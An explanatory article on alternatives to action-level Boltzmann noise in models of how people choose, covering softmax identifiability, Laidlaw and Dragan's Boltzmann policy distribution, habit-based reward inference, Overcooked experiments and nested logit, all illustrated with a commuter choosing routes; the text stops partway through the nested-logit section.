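# Alternatives to action-level Boltzmann noise in models of agent choice

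## What does action-level Boltzmann noise assume about a choice?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists try to infer what people want from what they do. People make mistakes, so this inference needs a model of how they err. An observer who ignores mistakes will read them as preferences, and one who attributes too many choices to mistakes will learn very little. The usual model in machine learning is action-level Boltzmann noise, or Boltzmann rationality. It assumes that a person may choose any option, with a probability that rises exponentially with the option's value. The name comes from a formula of the same form in statistical physics.

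*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) illustrates the model with a person who walks to work each day by route A, B or C. If the routes are worth 4, 5 and 1 to her, B is the best. But an observer sees her take A four days in a row and has to decide whether she prefers A or keeps making a mistake.

The vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent can learn to collect reward. The commuter's state is where she stands, and her actions are the moves she can make there. A reward function, R, represents what she wants by assigning a number to each action in each state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, such as one walk to work. The Q-value of an action is the total future reward she can expect if she takes it and then follows a given policy. Later rewards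 are often reduced by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the whole walk involves only one choice, made at her front door, the Q-values are 4, 5 and 1.

A planner is the procedure, rational or not, that turns her reward function into a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward function from her behaviour, which *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) describes as inverting a model of the planner. The observer has to supply this model, called the behavioural model, before the inference can start. If the observer models her as a perfect planner, a single walk along A rules out that B is worth more.

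Boltzmann noise is more forgiving. The probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over every action a′ available in s. Computer scientists call this a softmax. The inverse temperature β sets the noise level. At β = 1 the three routes have weights e⁴ ≈ 54.6, e⁵ ≈ 148.4 and e¹ ≈ 2.7, which add up to 205.7, so the commuter takes A on 27% of days, B on 72% and C on 1%.

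| β | Route A (worth 4) | Route B (worth 5) | Route C (worth 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| 1 | 27% | 72% | 1% |
| 2 | 12% | 88% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 99.3% | almost 0 |

Whether the walks along A are mistakes depends on how one interprets the softmax. Economists usually derive it from an agent who never errs. Each morning, every route gets a random bonus, drawn from a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, that the commuter sees and the observer does not. She takes the route with the highest total of reward and bonus. In machine learning, the usual derivation has her maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, that is, for spreading her choices. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat that bonus as a way to describe random mistakes. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline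 RL and IRL*, proves that with matching scales the two derivations give the same policy and the same distribution of data, so they can't be distinguished from any record of her walks.

The difference matters when somebody acts on the result. Suppose β is 1 and the city closes route A. If she took that route for good private reasons, the closure lowers the expected value of her best option, bonus included, from 5.33 to 5.02. If she took it by mistake, the closure raises her average reward from 4.68 to 4.93.

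### Where the noise enters when a walk has several steps

A single choice allows only one softmax, but two choices in a row allow several, and papers do not always specify which one they use. For example, the commuter might start at her front door, where she can take C, worth 1, or walk to a footbridge, worth nothing in itself. At the footbridge she chooses between A, worth 4, and B, worth 5. There is no discounting, and β is still 1.

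The policy that Skalse and colleagues call Boltzmann-rational applies the softmax to optimal Q-values. An action's optimal Q-value is the value it would have if the walker made no mistakes afterwards. At the bridge, she takes B with probability 73%. At the door, heading for the bridge has a value of 5, because a perfect walker would go on to B, and taking C has a value of 1. She therefore heads for the bridge 98.2% of the time and takes C 1.8% of the time.

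The maximum causal entropy policy instead uses soft Q-values, in which the value of reaching a state is (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q), a smoothed maximum over the actions available there. For the bridge this is log(e⁴ + e⁵) ≈ 5.31, which is the sum of her average reward from the bridge (4.73, since she sometimes takes A) and an entropy bonus for having a real choice there (0.58). Under this policy she heads for the bridge 98.7% of the time. The gap between the two policies is small in this example, but it grows with the number of decent options a move leads to, because each one adds to the soft value.

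Noise over trajectories draws a whole walk at once, with probability proportional to exp(β × total reward). That gives 27%, 72% and 1.3%, the same split as the maximum causal entropy policy. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026), a review of route-choice models, shows why. Each step's probability is exp(β · (Q − V)), where V is the soft value of the current state. Multiplying the step probabilities cancels the V of each intermediate state, which appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and leaves only the total reward and a constant. The derivation assumes that each move has a certain outcome, that rewards are not discounted, that the walker is sure to reach a destination, and that no loop is so rewarding that she would circle it for ever.

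Drawing whole trajectories can overvalue risky actions when outcomes are uncertain. Gleave and Toyer give the example of an agent with a safe two-step path to a goal and a shortcut that reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a loss of 100. The trajectory formula multiplies the weight of the successful shortcut by its probability of one half. This is equivalent to letting the agent choose the successful outcome in exchange for a reduction of log 2, about 0.69, in its return. If the goal is worth 1 and discounting is heavy enough, the formula favours the shortcut, although the safe path always has the higher expected return. An observer who fits this model to a cautious person therefore assumes a taste for risk that the person may not have.

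### Errors that do not depend on the past

Drawing a whole trajectory at once does not tie a person's choices together. Suppose a trajectory lasts a working week and its total reward is the sum of the five daily rewards. After four mornings on A, the three possible weeks have totals of 16 + 4, 16 + 5 and 16 + 1. The exponential of a sum is a product, so all three carry the same factor e¹⁶, which cancels when the observer works out the odds for Friday. Those odds are 27%, 72% and 1%, the same as on Monday. Laidlaw and Dragan state the general result that, under trajectory noise, the next action given the current state is independent of every earlier action.

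The probability that she walks along A four times in a row is about 0.5% at β = 1. An observer who is certain of her reward function and of β must attribute this to chance and keep predicting B, while one who can revise the reward function will conclude that she prefers A. Neither can conclude that she has a habit. Laidlaw and Dragan think habit is the most likely explanation, since people tend to repeat what they last did in the same place, whether from bias, muscle memory or limited computation. They cite work in behavioural psychology to support this.

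One could add yesterday's route to the state, since the model assumes choices are independent only given the state. Tran and colleagues list habitual plans and memory among the things that break a route-choice model when the state omits them. But the softmax depends only on Q-values, so adding yesterday's route helps only if the reward function rewards her for repeating it, and the model then represents her habit as something she wants.

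### Odds that ignore the rest of the menu

If route C closes, the commuter takes A 26.9% of the time and B 73.1%. If a fourth route worth 3 opens instead, she takes it 9% of the time, A 24% and B 66%. In every case the odds of B against A stay at 2.7 to 1, because they depend only on β and the difference between the values of A and B, not on the other routes in the choice set (the options she is choosing among).

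In psychology, this property is known as Luce's choice axiom. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it as the rule that the probability of choosing A from the full set equals the probability that the choice from the full set falls in a smaller set containing A, times the probability of choosing A when only the smaller set is on offer. For the commuter, 98.7% (A or B rather than C) times 26.9% (A when only A and B are on offer) gives 26.5%, the probability of choosing A from all three. Duncan Luce proved in the 1950s that this axiom, together with the requirement that every option has some chance against every other, is equivalent to a softmax over some set of scores, so anyone who uses a softmax is assuming the axiom.

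Luce called his choice axiom a "canon of probabilistic rationality". Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues support this view with a theorem that keeps the axiom but drops the requirement that every option has some chance of being chosen. The agent then identifies the best options by a consistent preference and uses the softmax only to break ties among them, so a commuter who never takes a worse route can satisfy the axiom. Errors arise from requiring every option to have some chance, which Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues find unduly restrictive because it can let an agent choose plainly dominated options.

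The axiom seems to describe walkers least well where routes overlap. It implies that the new route draws the same proportion of walkers from each old route, whether it crosses a different part of town or overlaps with B for most of its length. Tran and colleagues note that shared stretches of road make the values of whole routes correlated.

### Errors that depend only on value gaps

Luce's theorem gives each option a score but leaves open what the score measures. Boltzmann noise adds the assumption that an action's score is β times its Q-value, with the same β everywhere. So two pairs of options with the same gap in value have the same odds, however different they are in other ways. For example, B might beat A by 1 because A goes over a hill that the commuter can see from her door, or because of the timing of six sets of traffic lights, which she would need pencil and paper to work out.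 In both cases, the formula with β = 1 predicts that she chooses A on 27% of days.

Most people would expect more mistakes with the traffic lights, but the formula has a term only for the value of an option, not for the effort of finding that value. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) makes β a function of the state. In some derivations of the softmax, 1/β represents how hard information is to obtain, so β is lower when information is harder to obtain. With a constant β, though, an observer who sees her do badly at the traffic lights can explain it only by lowering their estimate of the gap in reward.

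### What the observer can recover

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it, given the behavioural model. With unlimited data, the observer would know the commuter's three choice frequencies. If the assumptions above hold, the log odds of B against A, log(72.1/26.5) = 1.0, equal β times B's reward minus A's.

Choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the rewards, so behaviour can't separate the two. Rewards of 8, 10 and 2 with β = 0.5 give the same 27%, 72% and 1% as rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 with β = 10. The same holds for longer walks, because if β is halved and every reward is doubled, every Q-value, soft or optimal, also doubles. A careless commuter who cares a great deal behaves just like a careful one who cares little. The two explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same behaviour in every situation observed.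 A negative β with the sign of every reward reversed would fit as well, and only the convention that β is positive rules it out. In 2018, Armstrong and Mindermann proved a theorem about the wider problem, in which the planner itself is unknown.

Suppose somebody hands the observer the true β. Skalse and colleagues prove that even then both the Boltzmann-rational policy and the maximum causal entropy policy leave part of the reward undetermined. The main gap is potential shaping, a change to the reward function of the form

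R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the next state and Φ, the potential, assigns any number at all to each state (zero to a final one). It works like a loan. Moving into a state pays out its potential, and moving on pays it back.

In the footbridge example, if Φ is 3 at the bridge and 0 at home and at work, reaching the bridge is worth 3 instead of 0, the last leg of A drops from 4 to 1, and the last leg of B drops from 5 to 2. The complete walks are still worth 4, 5 and 1, the gap between A and B at the bridge is still 1, and the soft value of setting out for the bridge is still 5.31. So we can't tell from the commuter's choices whether she enjoys the walk to the bridge or only what comes after it. If Φ is also −10 at home, every walk gains 10 and her choices stay the same, so we can't tell whether she likes going to work at all either.

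Shaping leaves the policy unchanged because it shifts every Q-value in a state by the same amount, −Φ(s), which cancels in the softmax. Kang also gives the converse, crediting it to Magnac and Thesmar (2002) and to Cao and colleagues (2021). If two reward functions over states and actions produce the same maximum causal entropy policy, they differ only by a potential. Economists usually resolve this ambiguity by assuming that the reward of one action in each state is known, then inferring the other rewards from the data. In a well-known model of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, and the modeller supplies its cost. Kang likewise sets the scale of the noise to 1 by convention.

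If rewards may depend on where an action happens to lead, they can also vary in a way that leaves her choices unchanged, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution. Suppose a crossing on route B is red half the time. A penalty of 2 at red and nothing at green has the same effect on her choices as a penalty of 1 at either colour, because only the average enters the Q-value. The ambiguity is harmless until the city changes the timing of the lights. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward function learned under one set of transition probabilities can be almost arbitrary in the states where a new set differs.

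A commuter who always took B would reveal only that B was best. The noisy commuter also reveals that B beats C by four times as much as it beats A, and the observer learns this from the days on which she took the worse routes. Skalse and colleagues similarly note that when people compare pairs of trajectories, answers with Boltzmann noise carry more information about reward than perfect answers do, but this result depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on infinite data. They add that human demonstrations are rarely Boltzmann-rational in practice. If the observer assumes the wrong form of noise, the estimated sizes of the gaps between options are the first thing to become inaccurate.

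### When a lost scale matters

For many purposes, the missing scale doesn't matter. A reward function ranks policies by their expected total reward. "Always B" earns 5, "always A" earns 4, and tossing a coin between B and C earns 3. Doubling the scale changes these figures to 10, 8 and 6 but keeps the order. Shaping also keeps the order, because it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) derives this from the loan structure. Over a long enough trajectory, only the potential of the starting state remains, and the policy doesn't affect it.

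*STARC* (2023) shows that, in a fixed environment, two reward functions rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only by potential shaping, multiplication by a positive constant and S′-redistribution. Boltzmann noise with an unknown β leaves the reward function undetermined up to the same transformations. An observer therefore has enough information to advise this commuter in this town, as long as the behavioural model is right. Tran and colleagues point out that route choices can also yield ratios such as the value of time, the rate at which a traveller trades minutes for money, provided the modeller normalises the scale and no unobserved factor affects both time and cost.

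Choice frequencies alone don't show whether one person would lose more than another. Take two commuters who both split their walks 27%, 72% and 1% between routes A, B and C, one with rewards of 4, 5 and 1 and β = 1, the other with rewards of 8, 10 and 2 and β = 0.5. The council has to dig up route B outside one of their houses. Moving from B to A would reduce the first commuter's reward by 1 and the second's by 2, but their walks don't reveal who would lose more. An analyst who sets β = 1 for both will conclude that they would lose equally, but only because of that assumption.

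The same is true of one person in two situations. Suppose that on Friday evenings the commuter's share of walks along B drops from 72% to 57%, with 35% on A and 8% on C. If her rewards are unchanged, then β has halved, which we could interpret as tiredness. If β is unchanged, then every gap in reward has halved, which we could interpret as her being in less of a hurry to get home. Both accounts fit the frequencies perfectly, but they have different implications for whether she would welcome being directed to B.

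## What changes if people are consistent in their mistakes?

An observer who uses action-level noise can explain four walks along A only as chance or as a preference. Laidlaw and Dragan make room for habit by changing what the person draws at random. In their model, the Boltzmann policy distribution, she draws one whole policy and keeps it. The probability of policy π is proportional to

μ(π) · exp(β · J(π)).

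Here J(π) is the policy's expected return, the total discounted reward it earns on average, and μ is the base measure, which gives each policy a weight before reward is considered. Good policies are still more likely than bad ones, but a person who draws a mediocre policy will keep making the same mistakes.

Past actions therefore help to predict future ones. The observer starts with the distribution above as a prior, or beliefs held before seeing any data. After each action, the observer multiplies each policy's weight by the probability that the policy gave to that action, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. These new weights are called the posterior, and the observer uses them to average the policies' predictions of the next action. The reward function stays fixed throughout, so odd behaviour changes the observer's beliefs about her habits but not about her preferences.

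### A commuter with three habits

In the full model, the commuter's policy can be any split of days between the three routes. A version with only three policies is easier to work by hand. Its numbers illustrate the model and don't come from Laidlaw and Dragan's paper. Suppose the commuter has an A, B or C habit, and takes her habitual route on 80% of days and each other route on 10%. The routes are worth 4, 5 and 1 as before, β is 1, the base measure gives the three habits equal weight, and J counts the reward of a single day.

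The A habit earns an average of 0.8 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.8 a day, the B habit 4.5 and the C habit 1.7. Taking exponentials gives weights of 44.7, 90.0 and 5.5, so the prior is 32% for the A habit, 64% for B and 4% for C. On the first morning, the forecast probability of A is 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.1 × 0.68, or about 32%. Action-level noise gives 27%, so the two forecasts are close at this point.

One walk along A multiplies the weight of the A habit by 0.8 and the weights of the other two habits by 0.1, which raises the forecast of A to 65%. The forecast rises to 78% after a second walk and reaches its maximum of 80% after four, because the observer is by then almost certain of the A habit. With action-level noise and the same rewards, the forecast for the fifth morning is still 27%.

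### What the base measure adds

Laidlaw and Dragan's base measure uses a separate Dirichlet distribution for each state. A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over the ways to split 100% probability among options, such as three routes. Theirs has a single parameter, α, shared by all actions. At α = 1, every split is equally likely. Below 1, most of the weight goes to splits close to "always the same route", and above 1, it goes to splits close to a third each.

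Setting β to 0 isolates the effect of α, because only the base measure then matters. The forecast of A after k walks along A in n days is (α + k) / (3α + n). Before any walks this is one third, whatever α is. After four walks along A in four days it is 91% for α = 0.2, 71% for α = 1 and 41% for α = 10. A smaller α therefore means that the observer expects people to be more consistent. If β goes back to 1 and α shrinks towards 0, the only policies left are "always A", "always B" and "always C", with probabilities of 27%, 72% and 1%. The forecast for Monday is then the same as the softmax's, and on every later day she does what she did on Monday.

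Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2 in most of their experiments. Setting α to 1 predicted real people's behavior less well, which they take as support for the assumption that people are consistent.

The base measure treats each state separately, so any link between a walker's choice at one junction and her choice at the next comes from the expected return. If she starts to pass an obstacle on the right, for example, she loses time by turning back at the next step, so policies that keep to the right at both steps get more weight than policies that switch sides.

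### Approximating a distribution over policies

Three habits are easy to list, but a video game has far too many policies to list. Laidlaw and Dragan instead use a neural network that takes the current state and a latent vector, which is a list of random numbers, and outputs a probability for each action. Each latent vector gives one complete policy.

They then train the network so that its spread of policies matches the Boltzmann policy distribution as closely as possible. The measure of mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and minimising it amounts to maximising

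β × (average return of the policies) + (entropy of the distribution over policies).

The return term favours the best policy and the entropy term keeps the policies diverse. Standard reinforcement learning can handle the return, but the entropy is intractable in so many dimensions. Laidlaw and Dragan therefore rewrite the entropy as a constant minus the divergence between the network's policies and the base measure, and train a second network, a discriminator, to estimate that divergence. The discriminator is given ten states and the actions a policy takes in them. It learns to give high scores to policies from the first network and low scores to policies from the base measure. In theory, the average score of a perfectly trained discriminator equals the divergence. The first network is thus trained to produce policies that earn as much reward as possible while being hard for the discriminator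 to distinguish from random ones.

Laidlaw and Dragan acknowledge that training these two networks against each other is prone to instability. Showing the discriminator more than ten states made it worse. Their experiments test an approximation, and it is hard to know how far it is from the exact distribution.

Forecasting a person's next move requires a further approximation. One method estimates which latent vectors fit the person's moves so far, treating each number in the vector as independent of the others. The other samples 50,000 policies, has each play one game, and trains a sequence model on these games to predict each move from everything before it. The sequence model predicted real people better, probably because it doesn't assume independence.

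### Tests of prediction

The first test used a small grid with an apple tree in one corner, a basket in the opposite corner and an obstacle between them. Simulated people walked back and forth with apples, and each had a usual way round the obstacle in each direction. Laidlaw and Dragan varied how often the walkers kept to it, from half the time (no habit) to always. They scored each model by cross-entropy, which penalises a forecast for giving low probability to what happened. The policy distribution did best on the most consistent walkers. It also beat Boltzmann noise on the walkers who chose a side at random each time, since action-level noise always leaves some chance of turning back halfway, which these walkers never did.

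The second test used real people playing Overcooked, a game where two cooks share a kitchen and deliver soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and Ho, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research, and Laidlaw and Dragan used data from the same project. The task was to predict a player's next move from the game so far. The test covered three kitchens, with games of about three minutes. Before each game, the policy distribution used no human data, only the rules and the reward function, which everyone knew.

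Neither the Boltzmann model nor a model of an optimal player did better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, which trains a network to copy recorded human moves and requires many earlier games from the same kitchen.

The "no better than random" result partly reflects how often people stood still. More than half of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model can score well just by predicting "stay" often. In one check, Laidlaw and Dragan removed the reward function and updated on random policies from the base measure. On the full data, this seemed to rival behaviour cloning. When they left out the "stay" actions, it predicted poorly, while Boltzmann noise improved but remained behind the policy distribution, which was itself slightly less accurate than behaviour cloning. So the ability to adapt during a game accounts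 for much of the score on the full data, and knowing the reward matters for predicting actions other than "stay".

The choice of β may also have hurt the Boltzmann model's results. Laidlaw and Dragan set β to 10 for both models, because lower values led to almost no soup, and didn't fit β to the players. A Boltzmann model with β = 0 guesses at random, so one with a fitted β would have done at least as well as chance. Even then, it couldn't have learned a player's habits during the game.

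### Tests with a simulated partner

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial cooks to work with a human partner. Each cook trained with partners drawn from one of the models of human behaviour. The cooks trained with the policy distribution did consistently better than those trained with Boltzmann noise. They also came close to cooks trained with a behaviour-cloned partner, though not in every kitchen.

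If the benefit comes from learning a partner's habits, a cook that remembers the partner's earlier moves should do better than one that sees only the current state of the kitchen. Laidlaw and Dragan trained both kinds and found little difference. They suggest that cooks with memory may be hard to train. Practising with many different partners may also have been enough, whether or not the cook could work out which one it had.

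The test may also have given memory little chance to help, because the partner was simulated. It was a network cloned from the recorded games of many people, and cloning of this kind blends their habits into one policy. Laidlaw and Dragan defend using this partner by citing Carroll and colleagues' finding that scores with it correlated well with scores with real people. But Carroll and colleagues also report that cooks trained with a human model had a weaker advantage when they played with real people. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, found that cloned players covered only a narrow part of what real players do.

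*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) warns that a cook trained against a cloned player can exploit a cloned test partner in ways that would not work on people. In Laidlaw and Dragan's comparison, this problem would inflate the results of the cloning-based method more than those of their own. Later studies have used real players. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), for example, 73 people each played with six AI partners, but there is no comparable result yet for the policy distribution.

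Where some human data exists, researchers can combine it with the assumption that people are roughly competent. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, started with a network that had learned to play Overcooked well and then trained it further on human games, so it only had to learn how people fall short. This needed much less data than starting from a random network and carried over better to new kitchens. Their users were simulated too, and the reward was again known.

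### From a habit back to a reward

All of these tests assume the observer knows what the person wants. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that if Boltzmann noise can't explain behaviour when the reward is known, it can't recover the right reward from behaviour either, and they expect the policy distribution to do better. They left testing this to future work, and nobody seems to have published a test since. Lerner designed a comparison of the policy distribution with two other models but did not run it, and it would have compared the models' forecasts of actions rather than the rewards they infer. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, most algorithms that infer rewards still assume either optimal behaviour or one of the two softmax policies.

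The commuter example suggests what such a test might find. (The calculations in the rest of this example are again illustrations and don't come from a published study.) Suppose the observer knows that her rewards are either (4, 5, 1), in which case she prefers B, or (5, 4, 1), in which case she prefers A. The table shows how strongly a run of walks along A favours the second set of rewards.

| Days of A in a row | Odds under action-level noise | Odds under three habits |
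|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 1.70 to 1 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 1.97 to 1 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 2.01 to 1 |
| 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 2.01 to 1 |

Under action-level noise, her choice each morning is a new draw, so each walk along A multiplies the odds that her rewards are (5, 4, 1) rather than (4, 5, 1) by e ≈ 2.7. Under the habit model, she drew only once, when she acquired her habit. Watching her for longer makes the observer surer that she has the A habit, but gives no further evidence of why she acquired it. She would have had a 64% chance of acquiring it with rewards of (5, 4, 1) and a 32% chance with (4, 5, 1), so the odds can never exceed 2.01 to 1.

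The same holds for the full model. If her policy is π, the odds in favour of reward function R′ over R are exp(β · (J′(π) − J(π))) times a factor that doesn't depend on what she does. Watching her for more days helps the observer identify π, but once π is known, further days add no information about her reward function.

The ceiling can be higher than 2 to 1. If J counts the reward of a five-day week, every gap in return is five times as large and the ceiling rises to 33 to 1, so a given β doesn't mean the same thing in the two models. More days of the same walk don't raise the ceiling, but more kinds of decision do. If she has a separate habit for the walk home, with routes worth the same amounts for the same reasons, that habit is a second draw, and two A habits give odds of about 4 to 1.

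Whether the habit model makes better inferences or only weaker ones depends on whether people have habits. Suppose they do, and that everybody's rewards are (4, 5, 1). About a third of commuters will have the A habit anyway. Suppose an observer follows one of them for 20 days and sees A 16 times, B twice and C twice. If the observer assumes action-level noise, she will favour the wrong reward function by more than a million to one. Under the habit model she will still favour the wrong one, but only by 2 to 1. If the commuter instead chooses afresh every morning, using the habit model discards good evidence.

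We can't tell from her record alone which model is right. Someone with the A habit takes A on 80% of days and B and C on 10% each, and given the habit, her choices on different days are independent. Action-level noise with β = 1 produces the same pattern if B and C are worth the same and A is worth ln 8 ≈ 2.08 more. An observer who is free to choose the rewards can therefore explain her behaviour equally well as a habit or as a preference.

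### Many people, and a base measure that acts like a preference

With many commuters, the observer sees many draws. Suppose the commuters all have the same rewards, and a large survey finds that 32% have the A habit, 64% the B habit and 4% the C habit. Rewards of (4, 5, 1) predict these shares if the base measure gives the habits equal weight. Under the same base measure, rewards of (5, 4, 1) predict 64%, 32% and 4%, so the survey seems to rule them out.

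It does so only because the weights are equal. Suppose the base measure gives 14.1% to the A habit, 57.4% to the B habit and 28.5% to the C habit. Rewards of (5, 4, 1) multiply these by 90.0, 44.7 and 5.5, which gives 32%, 64% and 4% after rescaling. Perhaps most people prefer A, but every map suggests B to newcomers, and many of them never change. An unequal base measure like this works as a default policy, which is what people do before they spend any effort on the decision. However many commuters we observe, and for however many days, we can't distinguish this town from one in which people prefer B and start with equal weights.

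For any two reward functions R and R′, multiplying the base measure by exp(β · (J(π) − J′(π))) exactly cancels the effect of replacing R with R′. Laidlaw and Dragan's Dirichlet distribution rules out this adjustment because it gives every action in a state the same α. This symmetry is a reasonable starting assumption when the reward is known and the aim is to predict behavior, but when the aim is to infer the reward, it determines which reward is inferred. The ambiguities of scale and potential shaping remain.

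The model separates two kinds of inconsistency. Variation in one person's choices from day to day shows how random her policy is, and variation between people shows how widely their policies differ. Action-level noise has a single β for both. But even the variation between people need not be error, since they might want different things.

Yu and colleagues take that view of the same game, treating a player's consistent deviations as the result of a reward function that only the player knows. In one of their kitchens, onion soup is the quickest way to score, but a player may prefer to cook with tomatoes. Yu and colleagues trained an artificial cook with partners that had many different hidden rewards. With a scripted partner that only added tomatoes, the cook scored 278 points on average, while three rival methods scored between 16 and 23. In tests with 60 volunteers, it was also the only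 artificial cook that correctly added tomatoes to a pot a player had started filling with them.

Yu and colleagues also prove that for any fixed policy there is some hidden reward function under which it is a best response. This is less impressive than it sounds, since every policy is optimal if all rewards are zero. But it shows why we can't tell from success in the kitchen whether a player who keeps reaching for tomatoes is making a mistake. Laidlaw and Dragan would call the habit a systematic error and Yu and colleagues would call it a preference, but a good partner would hand over the tomatoes either way.

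One solution is to learn about the base measure from another source. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, propose learning from the behaviour of agents whose rewards are already known, without assuming any particular model of error. For the commuters, this would mean counting how many people known to prefer B walk along A anyway. The method relies on people with unknown preferences making the same kinds of mistakes as those with known preferences.

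### An earlier prior on how good a policy is

Before Laidlaw and Dragan, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) put probabilities on whole policies in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*. They called the softmax "rather awkward and hard to justify" as a model of an agent's policy. They thought it more natural to state a belief about how far the policy falls short of the best one, and unlike Laidlaw and Dragan, they used that belief to infer rewards.

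Their method works in the opposite direction, from policies to rewards. The observer starts with a prior over policies and updates it on the agent's behaviour, without using reward. For each policy that remains plausible, the observer then finds the reward functions for which it is ε-optimal, meaning that its expected return in every state is less than ε below the best possible. The observer also sets a prior over ε and, for each value of ε, divides the probability among these reward functions according to a measure λ.

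Suppose long observation shows that the commuter takes A on 80% of days and each other route on 10%. If her rewards are (4, 5, 1), she earns 3.8 a day, which is 1.2 below the best possible. If they are (5, 4, 1), she earns 4.5, which is 0.5 below the best. Let λ treat the two reward functions equally, and let the prior over ε be exponential with rate c, so that a larger c means more confidence in her competence. Neither reward function qualifies when ε is below 0.5, so that part of the prior drops out. Only (5, 4, 1) qualifies between 0.5 and 1.2, and the two share the probability equally above 1.2. The odds in favour of (5, 4, 1) are about 3 to 1 if c is 1, 7 to 1 if c is 2, and 1.8 to 1 if c is 0.5. As with habits, watching her for longer doesn't raise these odds, but a stronger assumption that she is rational does.

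Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf prove a bound on the error from using a limited sample of policies when the set of possible reward functions is finite. With K sampled policies and rewards between 0 and 1, the expected error in the estimated values is at most (2 + ½√(ln K)) / ((1 − γ)√K). For 10,000 policies and a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 0.7, where values can range from 0 to 20. The bound covers only this sampling error and doesn't guarantee that the true reward function gets most of the probability.

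They tested the method on simulated agents in a chain of five states. With long demonstrations, it consistently produced better policies than copying the agent did, while their softmax-based method converged slowly. This shows that the inferred rewards were good enough to act on in a small problem, but not that the method could distinguish human preferences from human mistakes.

As with Laidlaw and Dragan's base measure, there is no obviously neutral choice for the measure λ. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) proves that even if all reward functions are equally likely, some policies can be optimal for more of them than others. In the commuter's footbridge example, suppose the rewards for A, B and C are independent draws from the same distribution. "Go to the bridge and take A" is the best policy whenever A is worth most, which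 happens a third of the time. "Take C, but choose A if you find yourself at the bridge" is best only if C is worth most and A comes second, which happens a sixth of the time.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf set the prior over policies separately, so they can give these two policies equal weight, but the imbalance then appears in the rewards. If all four policies that never randomise are equally likely and the observer assumes almost no shortfall, the chance that C is her favourite route is one half before she has taken a step, compared with one third under λ alone.

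## What changes if several options are nearly the same?

Modelling habits doesn't fix another fault of the softmax. Its predictions depend on how finely somebody divides up the options. Suppose a map lists the commuter's route B twice, once for each pavement of the same streets. Both versions are worth 5 and β is still 1. The softmax now gives the two versions of B 42% each, C 1% and A 15%, down from 27%, even though the streets haven't changed.

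The economist Gérard Debreu objected in 1960 that Luce's theory mishandles options that are nearly the same. In the usual version of his example, commuters think a car and a blue bus are equally good, so half of them drive. The bus company then adds a red bus that is identical except for its paint. Bierlaire works through this case in *Nested logit models*. The softmax gives each of the three options a third, so the share of drivers falls from a half to a third. With ten colours of bus, it would fall to 9%. If nobody cares about paint, half the commuters should still drive and the buses should split the other half.

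The error follows from Luce's axiom, which keeps the odds of car against blue bus the same when the red bus becomes an option. Betancourt (2026) shows in *Discrete Choice Modeling* that if those odds are r to 1, adding the red bus lowers the share of drivers from r/(1 + r) to r/(2 + r). He adds that some fall would be reasonable if the red bus shortened waiting times or provided more seats.

Near-identical options also mislead an observer who uses the softmax to infer rewards from choices. If half the commuters drive and a quarter take each of two buses, the observer will infer that the car is better than either bus by log 2 ≈ 0.69 (at β = 1), even though all three are equally good.

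### Two repairs from choice theory

In the economists' derivation of the softmax, every option gets an independent random bonus. A red bus and a blue bus therefore get two draws, and the better of two draws tends to be higher than a single one. But most reasons to take the blue bus on a given morning, such as rain or a wish to read, are also reasons to take the red bus. Nested logit allows for this by grouping similar options into nests and letting the bonuses within a nest be correlated.

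*Generalized Extreme Value Models*, a set of lecture slides, presents the resulting probabilities as a choice of nest followed by a choice within it. Write V for β times an option's reward. Then

P(option i | nest k) = exp(Vᵢ / λₖ) / Σ exp(Vⱼ / λₖ),

P(nest k) = exp(λₖ Iₖ) / Σ exp(λₗ Iₗ), with Iₖ = log Σ exp(Vⱼ / λₖ).

The sums over j cover the options in nest k, and the sum over l covers all the nests. I, which *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis* calls the log-sum or inclusive value, measures how attractive the nest is. The parameter λ normally lies between 0 and 1. When λ is 1, the bonuses are independent and the formula reduces to the softmax. When λ is near 0, options in the same nest get almost the same bonus.

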